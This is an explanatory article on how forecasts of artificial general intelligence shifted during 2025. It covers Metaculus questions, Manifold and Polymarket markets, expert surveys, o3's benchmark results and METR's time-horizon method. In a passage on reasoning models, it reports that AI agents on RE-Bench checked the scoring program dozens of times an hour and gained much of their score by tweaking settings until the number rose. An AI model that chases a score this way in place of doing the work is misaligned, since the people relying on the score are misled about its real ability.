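# How AGI forecasts moved during 2025

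## What the AGI forecasts of 2025 asked

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that matches humans across most or all cognitive work. Members of forecasting websites give probabilities for when it will arrive, traders bet on it in prediction markets, academics answer surveys about it, and a few researchers publish dates under their own names. During 2025 the forecast dates moved earlier, then moved later by a larger amount. The meaning of these shifts depends heavily on what each forecast was about, because there is no agreed test for AGI and almost every forecaster used a different one.

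The forecasts also differed in who made them. A platform such as Metaculus or Manifold keeps a question open for years, lets members revise their answers at any time and publishes a running aggregate, so it records movement week by week. But the aggregate can move without anyone changing their mind, because the membership also changes. A survey collects answers once from a chosen group, often experts, and the next survey may come a year or more later and include different people. An individual forecast reflects only one person's opinion, but it usually comes with reasons, which aggregates mostly lack.

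Two kinds of AI system come up repeatedly in those reasons. A reasoning model is a language model trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI's o1 and o3 are the best-known early examples. Such models tend to do better when they use more computation on each question, an approach researchers call inference scaling. An agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a code editor, and takes many steps towards a goal with little supervision. Some definitions of AGI consist mostly of exams, on which reasoning models improved quickly. Others describe whole jobs, which require a working agent.

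### Medians, quartiles and means

A careful forecaster spreads probability over many possible dates instead of naming one. Metaculus can draw this probability distribution as a density (how much probability lies around each date) or as a cumulative curve (the probability that the event has happened by each date). The median is the date when the cumulative curve reaches 50%. The interquartile range runs from the 25% point to the 75% point, so the forecaster thinks the true date is as likely to fall inside it as outside.

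In February 2025, the aggregate forecast on Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly* (2020) had a median of April 2030 and an interquartile range from October 2026 to April 2038. It also gave a 1.7% probability to dates after 2199. The range extends three and a half years before the median and eight years after it. AGI timelines are nearly always skewed this way, because the predicted date can't be earlier than the day of the forecast but can be any amount later.

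That tail makes the mean much later than the median. The mean, which Manifold displays as the "expected" year, is the average of all the dates, weighted by their probabilities. If each slice of probability in the February figures is placed at the earliest date its band allows, a quarter falls in February 2025, a quarter in October 2026, a quarter in April 2030, 23.3% in April 2038 and the last 1.7% in 2200. The average is then late 2032, more than two and a half years after the median, and the true mean must be later still. The 1.7% alone adds almost three years to the average. Moving it from 2200 to 2500 would raise the mean by another five years without changing the median.

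Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly*, a market that copies the same question, has displayed an expected year of 2036. An expected year is a mean, so the gap between 2036 and a median of 2030 can't be read simply as disagreement. The market had only 23 traders, however, so the difference between a mean and a median may not explain the whole gap.

Forecasters have argued about whether to publish a median or an expected value. In the discussion thread *Metaculus and medians*, one participant complained that a median hides the upper tail, including the few people who hold extreme views and would bet more on them. Another replied that an expected value would be silly for some questions, such as a Metaculus question about AGI. The reply seems right for AGI dates, because the expected value depends on whether the tail ends in 2200 or 2500, and hardly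 anybody has a considered opinion on that.

The mode, or single most likely year, also causes confusion, because in a distribution with a long late tail it usually comes before the median. The AI Futures Project is the research group behind *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of April 2025. Its *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) is largely a complaint that newspapers compared the group's old mode with its new median and reported the difference as a change of mind. The group had changed its forecast, but by less than the newspapers reported.

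### The two Metaculus questions

Metaculus hosts two long-running AGI questions, which people commonly call the weak one and the strong one. Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and*, posed the weak question (number 3479) in January 2020, and by October 2025 about 1,700 people had forecast on it. It resolves when a single unified software system can do four things, all of them easy for a typical college-educated human:

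- Reliably pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, the text-only award in a former chatbot contest. In a Turing test, judges converse with a machine and with humans and try to tell them apart.
- Score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, such as Winogrande. The items are sentences with an ambiguous pronoun that a reader needs common sense to resolve.
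- Score at the 75th percentile of human students on the full mathematics section of an SAT exam from about 2015–2020, working from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data.
- Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and the standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

By 2025 the mathematics on the list was no longer a serious obstacle, but a developer that trains on much of the web would struggle to show that its model had seen fewer than ten SAT papers. Few developers had any commercial reason to teach a chatbot to play an Atari game. On Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, a trader who bet against it cited *Montezuma's Revenge* and the "unified system" rule. So the weak question may stay open partly because nobody tries to meet all its conditions, which has little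 to do with how capable the systems are.

The strong question (number 5121) opened in August 2020. Its four criteria, which Manifold reproduces in full, are harder:

- Reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test in which participants can exchange text, images and audio files. "Adversarial" means that the judges ask difficult questions designed to favour the humans and expose the machine.
- Control a robot well enough to assemble, from human-readable instructions, a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 car as sold around 2021, or an equivalent.
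- Score at least 75% in every subject and 90% on average on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues compiled.
- Solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a set of programming exercises, counting only the system's first answer to each.

One system has to do all of this, so a bundle of specialised programs would not count. The system should be able, for example, to explain its reasoning on an exam question or report its progress while it builds the car. The question can resolve through a direct demonstration of all four abilities, a confident and credible statement by the developers that their system has them, or a majority vote of a committee made up of the question's author and two AI experts he chooses. The answer is the date the system is first publicly described, even if a laboratory had held it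 privately for months.

In 2025, robotics looked like the criterion that AI would take longest to meet. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model of 2024, had already averaged 88.7% on MMLU. APPS was less clear, because GPT-4 had scored only 22% and most newer models had no published score. But on SWE-bench Verified, a different programming test, the best reported result had risen from 22.4% for GPT-4 to 71.7% for o3, so it was reasonable to expect similar gains on APPS. There had been no comparable progress in robotics. Some forecasters also had doubts about the Turing test, because a judge can unmask a commercial chatbot by asking for something that its developer's terms of service forbid.

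These criteria are a loose proxy for AGI and can err in either direction. The question would stay open if a system could do every desk job but couldn't assemble the model car. A system could also meet all four criteria and still be useless as an employee, because none of them tests whether it can see a project through over several weeks. News about disappointing agents should therefore have moved forecasts on the strong question less than forecasts about job automation, at least among members who had read the criteria.

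### How Metaculus combines its members' forecasts

The Metaculus Community Prediction is based on the median of members' forecasts, with more weight on recent ones. This is meant to make it respond to big changes of opinion but not to a few outliers. It excludes bots by default.

In Metaculus's own example, three members forecast 80%, 60% and 20% on a yes-or-no question, and the Community Prediction is 60%. When the member at 60% withdraws, it drops to 50%, although the other two haven't changed their forecasts. A predicted AGI date can also move without existing members changing their forecasts when many new members join after some piece of news.

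By default, Metaculus withdraws a forecast after 10% of the question's lifetime unless the member reaffirms it. The two AGI questions run for about 180 years, so a forecast from 2021 could remain active until 2039. The main protection against outdated forecasts is then the weighting by recency. Members also receive their scores only when a question resolves, which probably gives them little reason to keep an AGI forecast current.

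### Manifold, Polymarket and Kalshi

In a prediction market, participants buy and sell shares in an outcome, and the price serves as the probability. Manifold's markets run mainly on play money. Its best-known AGI market, *AGI When?*, resolves to the year when a system can pass a high-quality, adversarial Turing test, with no robot or exam involved. The market's creator described the criteria as still in draft and, for details of the test, pointed to another Metaculus question and to a public bet between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor.

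Traders had to work out for themselves what would count as a pass. In spring 2025 they discussed an experiment in which participants took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of five-minute conversations. One trader called the result strong evidence that a full pass was close, but others thought the experiment was nowhere near a high-quality test, and the market stayed open.

The dates on this market end in 2050. Traders also asked whether the last interval, 2049–2050, covered everything later, and one of them said it did. That caps the mean, since a trader who expects AGI in 2150 can only buy 2049–2050. Manifold's expected year still rose from 2031 in spring 2025 to 2046 by May 2026, with no obvious cause. Few people's beliefs can have moved that far, so the figure is best treated with suspicion.

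Manifold also has a set of yes-or-no markets on whether AGI will arrive before each coming year. Early in 2025 the price was 47% for "before 2028" and 57% for "before 2029", which implies a median during 2028. The markets define AGI broadly, as a system that can perform any intellectual task a human can, and traders disagreed about how to apply that definition, which makes the prices hard to interpret. On *Will we get AGI before 2026?*, some wanted to use the Turing-test criteria. One trader thought these were poor criteria, preferred a "drop-in remote worker" standard, and assumed that the market would resolve to yes only once AGI was obvious to an ordinary person.

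Polymarket and Kalshi, where people trade with real money, offered much narrower contracts in 2025, on whether OpenAI would announce during the year that it had created AGI. Such an announcement is easy to verify, but it is a company's public statement, and OpenAI might have made it early for publicity. OpenAI also had a contractual interest in declaring AGI, because Microsoft stood to lose access to OpenAI's technology once it reached AGI, which the two companies had reportedly defined as a system able to generate at least $100 billion in profits. A high price on these contracts could mean that traders expected great progress, or only that they expected OpenAI to claim it.

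### Survey milestones and coding milestones

Surveys of AI researchers usually ask about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This standard is more demanding than most of the others because it includes physical work. The answers also depend heavily on wording. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) cites a 2023 survey of AI academics whose median forecast was 2047 for unaided machines outperforming humans at every possible task, but 2116 for all human occupations becoming fully automatable. The 69-year gap is hard to explain, since machines that outperform people at every task should be able to do every occupation. The answers also changed depending on whether the survey asked for the probability by a given year or the year for a given probability. The AI Futures Project concluded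 that most experts had not thought much about the matter, which seems fair.

The group mostly avoids the term AGI and forecasts a series of more exact milestones. In its April 2025 forecast, the milestone was the superhuman coder. As *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) defines it, an AI company with a superhuman coder could use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human research engineers. Each agent would complete the coding tasks of AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The coding has to cover every researcher's area of expertise, but the definition doesn't include choosing which experiments to run.

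In December 2025 the AI Futures Project switched its headline milestone to the automated coder, a system that can replace an AI project's entire coding staff. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes this as the point at which the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. The automated coder is an easier target than the superhuman coder because it doesn't have to run in vast numbers or at high speed. Comparing the April date for the superhuman coder with the December date for the automated coder therefore understates how far the group's views had moved.

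For AGI itself, the AI Futures Project uses "top-human-expert-dominating AI" (TED-AI), a system at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The system does not need a robot body to qualify.

The April forecast assumed no large catastrophe, no government or self-imposed slowdown and no major disruption of supply chains, whereas the Metaculus questions don't have these conditions. It also dated the milestone to when the leading company has the system internally. Lifland and Jurkovic estimated the usual gap between internal and public systems at a little over a month, with an 80% interval from about a week to six months.

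### One set of beliefs, three dates

A post on the blog Planned Obsolescence argued that for someone who expects powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple the median forecast. For example, AGI might be two years away under one definition and four years away under another.

In April 2025, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project had a median forecast of 2030 for the superhuman coder and added a year to get 2031 for AGI in the TED-AI sense, according to the project. Suppose someone who shares both views also forecasts the strong Metaculus question. They expect a system to meet the three software criteria fairly soon but are less sure about the model car. The probabilities below are invented, and the last column is the product of the two before it, which assumes that progress in software and in robotics is independent.

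| By the end of | Software criteria | Model car | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2031 | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| 2032 | 85% | 55% | 47% |
| 2033 | 90% | 60% | 54% |

The median for the strong question falls in 2033. This person can truthfully give their timeline as "2030", "2031" or "2033" without having changed their mind.

Independence is probably too strong an assumption, since AI that speeds up research should speed up robotics too. If the software criteria were always met by the time a system could build the car, the chance of both would equal the chance of building the car, and the median would move earlier, to the end of 2031. Forecasters could also put the dates in a different order. The strong question's exams are far easier than matching top experts at nearly everything, so a forecaster who was hopeful about robots but doubtful about expert-level work would put the strong question some way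 before TED-AI.

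## The recorded forecasts, December 2024 to January 2026

Almost every forecaster used a different definition of AGI, so the clearest evidence of changing opinion comes from a single question that stayed open throughout the period. The strong question on Metaculus has the fullest record. In 2020 its median forecast put AGI about 50 years away. By December 2024 the median was seven years away, so the changes during 2025 were small compared with the earlier ones.

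### The strong question on Metaculus

On 22 December 2024, the median forecast for Metaculus' question *When will the first general AI system be devised* was 1 January 2032. This value and most of the later ones below come from dated copies of the question's page. The values for the start of 2025 and for January 2026 come from *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* (Wiblin, 2026), a podcast episode from the careers charity 80,000 Hours. The "wait" is the time from the date of the reading to the median date.

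| Date of reading | Median | 25% to 75% | Forecasters | Wait (years) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 December 2024 | 1 January 2032 | July 2027 to April 2043 | 1,437 | 7.0 | Metaculus |
| Start of 2025 | July 2031 | – | – | 6.5 | Wiblin |
| 4 February 2025 | Mid-2030 | December 2026 to March 2039 | – | 5.4 | Metaculus |
| 22 February 2025 | 4 April 2030 | October 2026 to April 2038 | 1,499 | 5.1 | Metaculus |
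| 9 August 2025 | July 2032 | November 2027 to December 2041 | 1,741 | 6.9 | Metaculus |
| Late October 2025 | May or June 2033 | – | – | 7.6 | Metaculus |
| 29 January 2026 | November 2033 | – | – | 7.8 | Wiblin |

The median fell by 21 months in about two months, reaching its low in February. By August it had risen past its December level, and it gained another 16 months by the end of January 2026. Wiblin described the change over the year as an extension of two and a half years, although his two dates are 28 months apart. The total rise to the end of January 2026 is 22 months if measured from the December copy, 28 from New Year and 43 from the February low.

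Part of any such rise only reflects the passage of time. The median moved 22 months later between the first and last rows, but thirteen months passed, so the wait grew by only about nine months. Measured from the February low, it grew by 2.7 years. Comparing only December 2024 with January 2026 therefore hides most of the reversal that followed February.

Between December 2024 and February 2025, the upper quartile fell by five years, from April 2043 to April 2038, while the lower quartile fell by less than ten months. The early dip therefore came mostly from members, old or new, giving less weight to distant dates. The chance of AGI within two or three years changed much less. By August the upper quartile had risen to December 2041, still earlier than before the dip, but the lower quartile was four months later than in December 2024. The aggregate forecast then gave slightly less weight to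 both very early and very late dates than it had in December.

A median can also make a change of opinion look bigger than it is. If probability is spread evenly between the lower quartile and the median, the chance of a strong AGI by the end of 2027 was about 27% in December 2024, 34% in late February and 25% in August. The median over those readings went from 2032 to 2030 and back to 2032. The distribution is fairly flat around the median, with only about four or five percentage points in each year, so a shift of a few points moves the median by a year or more. Every median in the table also falls well inside all of the table's interquartile ranges.

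### How reliable the Metaculus series is

The contents of a saved web page can be older than the date on the copy. One copy stored in October and November 2025 gives 29 November 2031 as the Metaculus forecast for the strong question, but its contents almost certainly date from before 22 December 2024. It lists 1,421 forecasters, while the question already had 1,437 on that day, and the number otherwise rises steadily from copy to copy. If the forecast were from autumn 2025, it would mean a sudden fall of a year and a half.

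The same test rules out a value that would otherwise look like a November 2025 reading on the weak question. That copy shows a Metaculus forecast of 12 November 2027 with 1,516 forecasters, but the question already had more than 1,550 by 21 December 2024. The copy of the strong question dated 22 February 2025 may also be a few weeks older than that. This would change the order of the two February readings, but the median is in 2030 in both.

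A bigger problem is that the table has no dated value for the strong question between February and August 2025. The median may have fallen below April 2030 in March or started to rise almost immediately. The table is therefore too sparse to match the turning point to a particular product release or publication.

The number of forecasters on the strong question also grew by 242 between the February and August copies. By one rule of thumb, a Metaculus aggregate can move substantially once the number of new forecasts reaches the square root of the number of existing forecasters, or about 40 new forecasts in this case. Newcomers could have produced much of the rise even if the existing forecasters had not changed their forecasts.

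There is a hint of this in a related question with a stable membership. Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* had a median of 4 December 2028 and 171 forecasters in February 2025. By mid-October, with only four more forecasters, the median was 10 May 2029. It had moved by five months, while the strong question's median had moved by more than three years. A similar test is one of the strong question's four criteria, so the two medians should move together to some extent. Perhaps the forecasters thought the delay would come from the other criteria, such as robotics. It's also possible that few of the 171 had revisited their forecasts since February, in which case the median may not reflect what they believed by October.

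Changes to the question are another possible source of error. In August 2025 the strong question still had a closing date of 24 December 2199. Metaculus may have brought this forward to 2080 between October 2025 and February 2026, but that is unconfirmed. Cutting off the latest dates and spreading their probability over the rest would move the median earlier. If 4% of the probability lay after 2080, the new median would be the old 48th percentile, perhaps half a year earlier. Such a change could have hidden part of the rise in late 2025, but it could not have caused it.

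### The weak question on Metaculus

The weak question, which needs no robot, has a copy from July that narrows the gap in the middle of the year.

On 21 December 2024, the median forecast for Metaculus' question *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* was 11 December 2026. The first row below is an undated reading from before that day. The third also lacks an exact date, but the number of forecasters shows that it falls between 21 December 2024 and the July copy, probably early in that period.

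| Date of reading | Median | 25% to 75% | Forecasters | Wait (years) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 21 December 2024 | 21 October 2027 | December 2025 to March 2032 | 1,523 | – | Metaculus |
| 21 December 2024 | 11 December 2026 | September 2025 to October 2029 | 1,554 | 2.0 | Metaculus |
| About the end of December 2024 | 14 October 2026 | September 2025 to May 2029 | 1,581 | 1.8 | Metaculus |
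| 18 July 2025 | 2 May 2027 | December 2025 to May 2030 | 1,663 | 1.8 | Metaculus |
| 31 August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | January 2026 to June 2030 | 1,674 | 1.6 | Metaculus |
| 30 October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | – | About 1,700 | 2.0 | Metaculus |

Most of the fall in the median for the easier milestone came before 2025 began. It dropped by ten months by 21 December 2024, while only 31 people joined. On 22 December the strong question was still at January 2032, close to its date in the earlier copy. Members seem to have revised the easier milestone first and the harder one over the following weeks.

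From then on, the median date for the weak question mostly moved later at the same rate as time passed. Between 21 December 2024 and 30 October 2025, it moved later by just over ten months, so weak AGI was forecast to be two years away on both dates. It is hard to call this growing pessimism, but in the members' view ten months of AI progress had brought weak AGI no closer. Between July and the end of August, the median moved slightly earlier.

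The gap between the two medians changed more. In December 2024 members expected strong AGI about five years after weak AGI. The gap had shrunk to three and a half years in the readings from the winter dip, and by August it was back above five. Much of the strong question's dip and recovery therefore reflected changing views on how quickly AI would get from a chatbot that passes exams to a system that could also handle a robot and a much harder Turing test. Views on when the chatbot would arrive changed less.

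The lower quartiles look odd by the summer. At the end of August, with four months of the year left, the members still gave almost a 25% chance to dates up to the end of 2025. Some may have thought that an existing system already qualified, but the main reason is probably that members had not updated old forecasts.

The Metaculus and Manifold forecasts for weak AGI by the end of 2025 were fairly similar. In mid-March 2025, the price was 29% in a Manifold market with 268 traders. Interpolating between the lower quartile and the median of the Metaculus forecast from about New Year gives 32%.

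### Manifold's prices and its expected year

Manifold's traders were more optimistic than Metaculus forecasters about the stronger kinds of AGI. In early February 2025, they put the chance of AGI at 14% by the end of that year and 47% before 2028. On the same day, the forecast on the strong Metaculus question, again interpolated, was about 32% before 2028. Unlike the Metaculus question, Manifold's definition didn't require a robot, which alone might explain the 15-point difference.

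The 14% and 47% also imply that traders thought AGI was more likely to arrive in 2026 or 2027 than in 2025. They saw an 86% chance that it would not arrive in 2025, and in that case the remaining 33 points would amount to a 38% chance over the next two years. After a year without AGI, these traders could therefore still think it could arrive soon.

The expected year on Manifold's Turing-test market, the figure the site displayed most prominently, is much less useful. It stood at 2031 at some point in the spring of 2025 and had reached 2034 by 18 May. A three-year move within weeks would be a large change of opinion for any group, and the strong Metaculus question took months to move that far.

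Small trades on distant years can produce a jump of this size, because the expected year is a mean. One trader on Manifold complained that a single player could move it significantly when nobody was ready to push it back. The trader said that 2043 was priced at three times 2042 or 2044, though hardly anyone could believe it was that much more likely, and that its price jumped to 13% while they were writing the comment.

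Suppose the market's expected year is 2031 and someone's purchases add ten percentage points to the probability of 2043, taken evenly from the other years. The mean then rises by a tenth of the twelve-year difference, or 1.2 years. Moving about 16 points to the final interval would shift the mean from 2031 to 2034. Adding ten points to 2027 would make the mean less than five months earlier. The displayed year therefore responds most to trades on distant years, about which people have the least information.

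The trader also listed some mechanical causes. At that time the market had no limit orders (standing offers to buy or sell at a set price), which would have absorbed a sudden purchase. Traders also paid extra fees and had to sell all their shares in a given year at once. About 1,100 people were involved, but they were spread over some 25 separate years, so only a handful may be watching the price of a year like 2043.

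A median would have been steadier than the headline. When the headline was 2031, another trader added up the prices for 2025 to 2029 and got 62%, so the median was 2029 or earlier. Buying 2043 instead of 2035 would have changed the headline but not the median.

Thin trading can also keep a price from moving. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a small market that copies the strong Metaculus question, had an expected year of 2036.04 on 7 April 2025. A year later it still had 23 traders, and the expected year was 2036.38, a change of about four months in a period when the Metaculus median moved by years. It's more likely that the traders weren't paying attention than that they were unimpressed by events.

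These Manifold readings come from mirrors of the site, which can display old prices. A mirror dated December 2025 shows the Turing-test market at 2032, but it lists a trading volume of 650,000 units of play money, against 980,000 on the May mirror. Volume only accumulates, so the "December" figure must be older than the May one. Two mirrors from the same day in March 2026 also differ, showing expected years of 2038 and 2036. The series is therefore too noisy to date a change of opinion within 2025 or to confirm the size of the movement on Metaculus.

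### Bets on an announcement by OpenAI

In early February 2025, Polymarket's odds that OpenAI would announce AGI during the year were 27%, and Kalshi's were 24%. OpenAI made no such announcement in 2025, so both contracts resolved to "no".

The prices were much higher than Manifold's 14% for AGI itself. The difference implies at least a 10 to 13% chance that OpenAI would claim AGI in 2025 without meeting Manifold's definition. This assumes that traders on the different platforms held the same beliefs, which may not be true, since the platforms attract different people and only two use real money. Still, the difference suggests that traders took the possibility of a premature announcement seriously.

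Anyone confident that OpenAI would make no such statement could have bought "no" on Polymarket for about 73 cents and received a dollar at the end of the year, a return of roughly 37% before fees. The availability of that return means that few people with money to spare were both confident and interested. The event didn't happen, but a single outcome is very little evidence about whether 27% was a sensible price for "yes".

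### The surveys

AI Impacts, a group that surveys people who publish in machine learning, asked about high-level machine intelligence in 2023 and again in December 2024. The median forecast moved from 2047 to 2042. Participants in the second survey answered before the main dip on Metaculus, and the results appeared only in September 2026, long after the recovery. The surveys are evidence that academic opinion had shifted toward earlier dates by the end of 2024, but they do not show how it changed during 2025.

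The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record in forecasting contests. The panel first met in the summer of 2025. According to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the question from that round that panelists answered again in April and May 2026 was about the impact of AI by 2040. It used a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, which puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. The institute based its comparison with 2025 on this question, and there is no matching AGI date from 2025 to compare with the later one.

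Among people who answered both times, the average expert forecast on the impact scale rose from 7.86 to 8.06. Superforecasters rose further, from 7.50 to 7.89, and the public hardly moved. About three quarters of the participants stayed within one point of their first answer. The two rounds were nine months apart, so they would not show whether participants became more sceptical in the autumn and changed their minds again in the spring.

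When the Forecasting Research Institute did ask for an AGI date in 2026, the median expert gave 2050. The standard was demanding: the system had to be on sale and outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The experts were forecasting the year in which more than half of the panelists would agree that such a system exists, which may differ from the year it first exists.

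That date is conditional on the agreement coming before 2100, which most of the experts expected. Suppose, for illustration, that a forecaster with a conditional median of 2050 gives an 80% chance of agreement before 2100. The unconditional probability of agreement by 2050 is then only 40%, so the unconditional median is later, at the date when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%. Even 2050 is 17 years after the 2033 forecast on the strong Metaculus question, and the difference in definitions explains only part of that gap. The Metaculus question requires a robot, but its exams are much easier and it doesn't require anyone to agree that the result is AGI.

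The Metaculus median on the strong question was January 2032 in December 2024, moved to 2030, and was at July 2032 in August 2025. Surveys nine months or more apart were unlikely to catch this swing. An organisation that polled the members only in December and August would have recorded a six-month shift and reported that opinion was stable.

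## December 2024 to April 2025: reasoning models, task-horizon data and AI 2027

When OpenAI announced its o3 model on 20 December 2024, the Metaculus median for strong AGI was at the start of 2032. Two months later it had moved to 2030. During those two months, the heads of the largest AI companies made unusually confident statements about AGI. In March and April 2025, researchers published a trend in the length of tasks that AI agents can complete, along with several forecasts that relied on it. Most of these developments pointed towards earlier dates, but one of the best-known forecasters moved his date later.

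### What o1 and o3 changed

OpenAI had released an early version of o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), o1 did better than 89% of competitors on programming-contest questions and answered a set of physics, biology and chemistry problems more accurately than people with PhDs.

The step from o1 to o3 took three months and was larger than most people expected.

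| Test | Contents | o3 | o1 | Best other result before o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | Visual puzzles that are easy for people and new to the model | 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times the computation | At most 32% | 53% |
| FrontierMath | Several hundred advanced mathematics problems | 25.2% | – | About 2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Real bugs from open-source software | 71.7% | 48.9% | 55% |

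ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) describes the organisation's own test of o3 on its puzzles. Kowatek's *OpenAI’s o3 shows remarkable progress on ARC-AGI, sparking debate on AI reasoning* gives the earlier results. The other o3 scores are OpenAI's claims, which SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details o3 reasoning model with record-breaking benchmark scores* (2024) and The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI o3 Model Is a Message From the Future* reported at the time.

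The ARC-AGI-1 result was probably the most surprising. François Chollet created the benchmark to test whether a system can adapt to problems unlike any it has seen. Scores had risen only from 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% for GPT-4o in 2024, although the models had become far larger. Chollet wrote that nobody could have got o3's score by giving GPT-4 more computing power. He suggested that an ordinary language model retrieves and applies a routine it learned in training, whereas o3 searches through many possible chains of thought (the working it writes out before it answers) for one that fits the new puzzle. He said this was speculation, since OpenAI had not explained how o3 works.

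The o3 results had caveats even at the time. OpenAI had trained the tested version on three quarters of ARC-AGI's public training puzzles, and ARC Prize had no version without that training for comparison. Even at the lower compute setting, o3 cost about $26 per puzzle, compared with about $5 for a person. OpenAI's FrontierMath chart also had a lower bar at about 7%, which was probably the score for a single attempt and the fairer comparison with the earlier 2%. Chollet did not think o3 was AGI, because it still failed some very easy puzzles. He expected it to score under 30% on the next version of his benchmark, and a smart person to score over 95%.

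The timing made the scores more persuasive. Until then, companies had improved their models mainly through pretraining, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text from the internet, but by late 2024 the gains from this seemed to be shrinking. Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* described o3 as a sign that the industry was starting to climb "its next hill". People who had expected progress to stall for lack of a new method could now see one working.

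### From checkable problems to messy work

Reinforcement learning needs a way to tell good answers from bad ones. In mathematics and programming, a computer can do this easily by comparing the answer with a known one or by running the code against tests. The developer can therefore let the model attempt each problem many times and reinforce the reasoning that led to correct answers. Most office work has no such check. A program can't easily grade a decision about which product to build, or an attempt to work out what an unclear client wants.

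The case for early AGI therefore rested partly on the hope that a model that had learned to plan, check its work and recover from mistakes on checkable problems would do the same on work that nobody can mark automatically. Jurkovic, a main author of the forecasts that accompanied *AI 2027*, thought it plausible that this training would generalise well. Lifland, the other main author, shared the intuition but was less sure. He noted that he and others had repeatedly been surprised by progress on easily checked benchmarks, then seen less real-world effect than they expected.

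Lifland and Jurkovic also asked professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch, who were more doubtful. The forecasters pointed to RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks with a program that can score the work at any time. AI agents used this program 25 to 37 times an hour, compared with 3.4 times for human experts, and got a substantial part of their performance from adjusting initial settings until the score improved. An agent that works this way may struggle without a score. This was fairly direct evidence against easy generalisation, although the agents were older than o3.

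### What the company leaders said

In January 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company was "now confident we know how to build AGI". Time reported that he also thought AI agents might "join the workforce" that year, and that he told Bloomberg AGI would probably arrive during Donald Trump's term, which ends in January 2029.

In a Davos interview the same month, quoted by Windows Central, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, said he didn't know whether systems "better than almost all humans at almost everything" would come in 2027. He said they could take longer, though not "a whole bunch longer". The Express Tribune's *AI may surpass humans in most tasks by 2027* (2025) summarised this as two to three years. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, put AGI at about three to five years away.

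These statements deserve some weight because the speakers had seen models that the public had not. But all of them ran companies that were raising or spending large sums on the expectation of rapid progress. Altman also used a modest idea of AGI. He called it "a very sloppy term" and had said in December that AGI would arrive sooner than most people thought and "matter much less". Amodei may not have changed his forecast, since Time had already listed him among those who thought AI could outsmart humans by 2026.

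Others in the field disagreed. Mustafa Suleyman, who ran Microsoft's AI division, thought there was too much uncertainty to say categorically whether AGI could be reached on existing hardware, partly because of robotics. More than 2,700 AI researchers surveyed gave a combined estimate of only a 10% chance that AI could outperform humans at most tasks by 2027.

### How METR measures a time horizon

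High scores on separate tests don't show how a model would cope with a longer piece of work. In March 2025 METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own, published a measure meant to fill this gap. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, compared models from 2019 onwards by the length of the tasks they could finish, counted in the time a skilled human would need. A later revision of the paper added o3. The method has five steps:

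1. METR assembled 170 tasks, nearly all related to software. The 66 shortest take a person between one and 30 seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. Another 97 take from a minute to 30 hours, and seven are machine-learning research projects of eight hours each.
2. Professionals with an average of about five years' experience attempted most of the tasks while METR timed them. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. For 21 tasks nobody had timed, researchers estimated the length.
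3. Each AI agent attempted each task about eight times, and METR counted every attempt as a success or a failure.
4. For each model, METR fitted a logistic curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the task's length. The model's time horizon is the length at which this chance is 50%.
5. METR plotted the logarithm of each frontier model's time horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line. The slope gives the doubling time.

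The logistic curve is *p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β), where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the model's 50% time horizon (the task length at which it succeeds half the time), and β measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a 50% horizon of about an hour and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, which corresponds to β = 1. Its predicted chance of success is then 20% on a four-hour task and 11% on an eight-hour one.

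A model with a one-hour time horizon is thus a long way from being able to take over an hour of someone's work. Across models, the 80% horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon, and there was too little data to measure a 95% horizon. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) used this gap to explain why models at the time could beat experts on exams but not do the job of a remote assistant.

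GPT-2 had a time horizon of two seconds in 2019, and o3 reached 110 minutes in 2025, which is almost twelve doublings in about six years. The fitted doubling time was 207 days, or roughly seven months, with a 95% confidence interval from 166 to 240 days. The doubling time for the 80% horizon was nearly the same.

### The extrapolation to month-long tasks

METR extended the line to a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours. It chose a month partly because new employees typically need about that long to become useful, so a system with that horizon might be able to learn the context of a job as people do.

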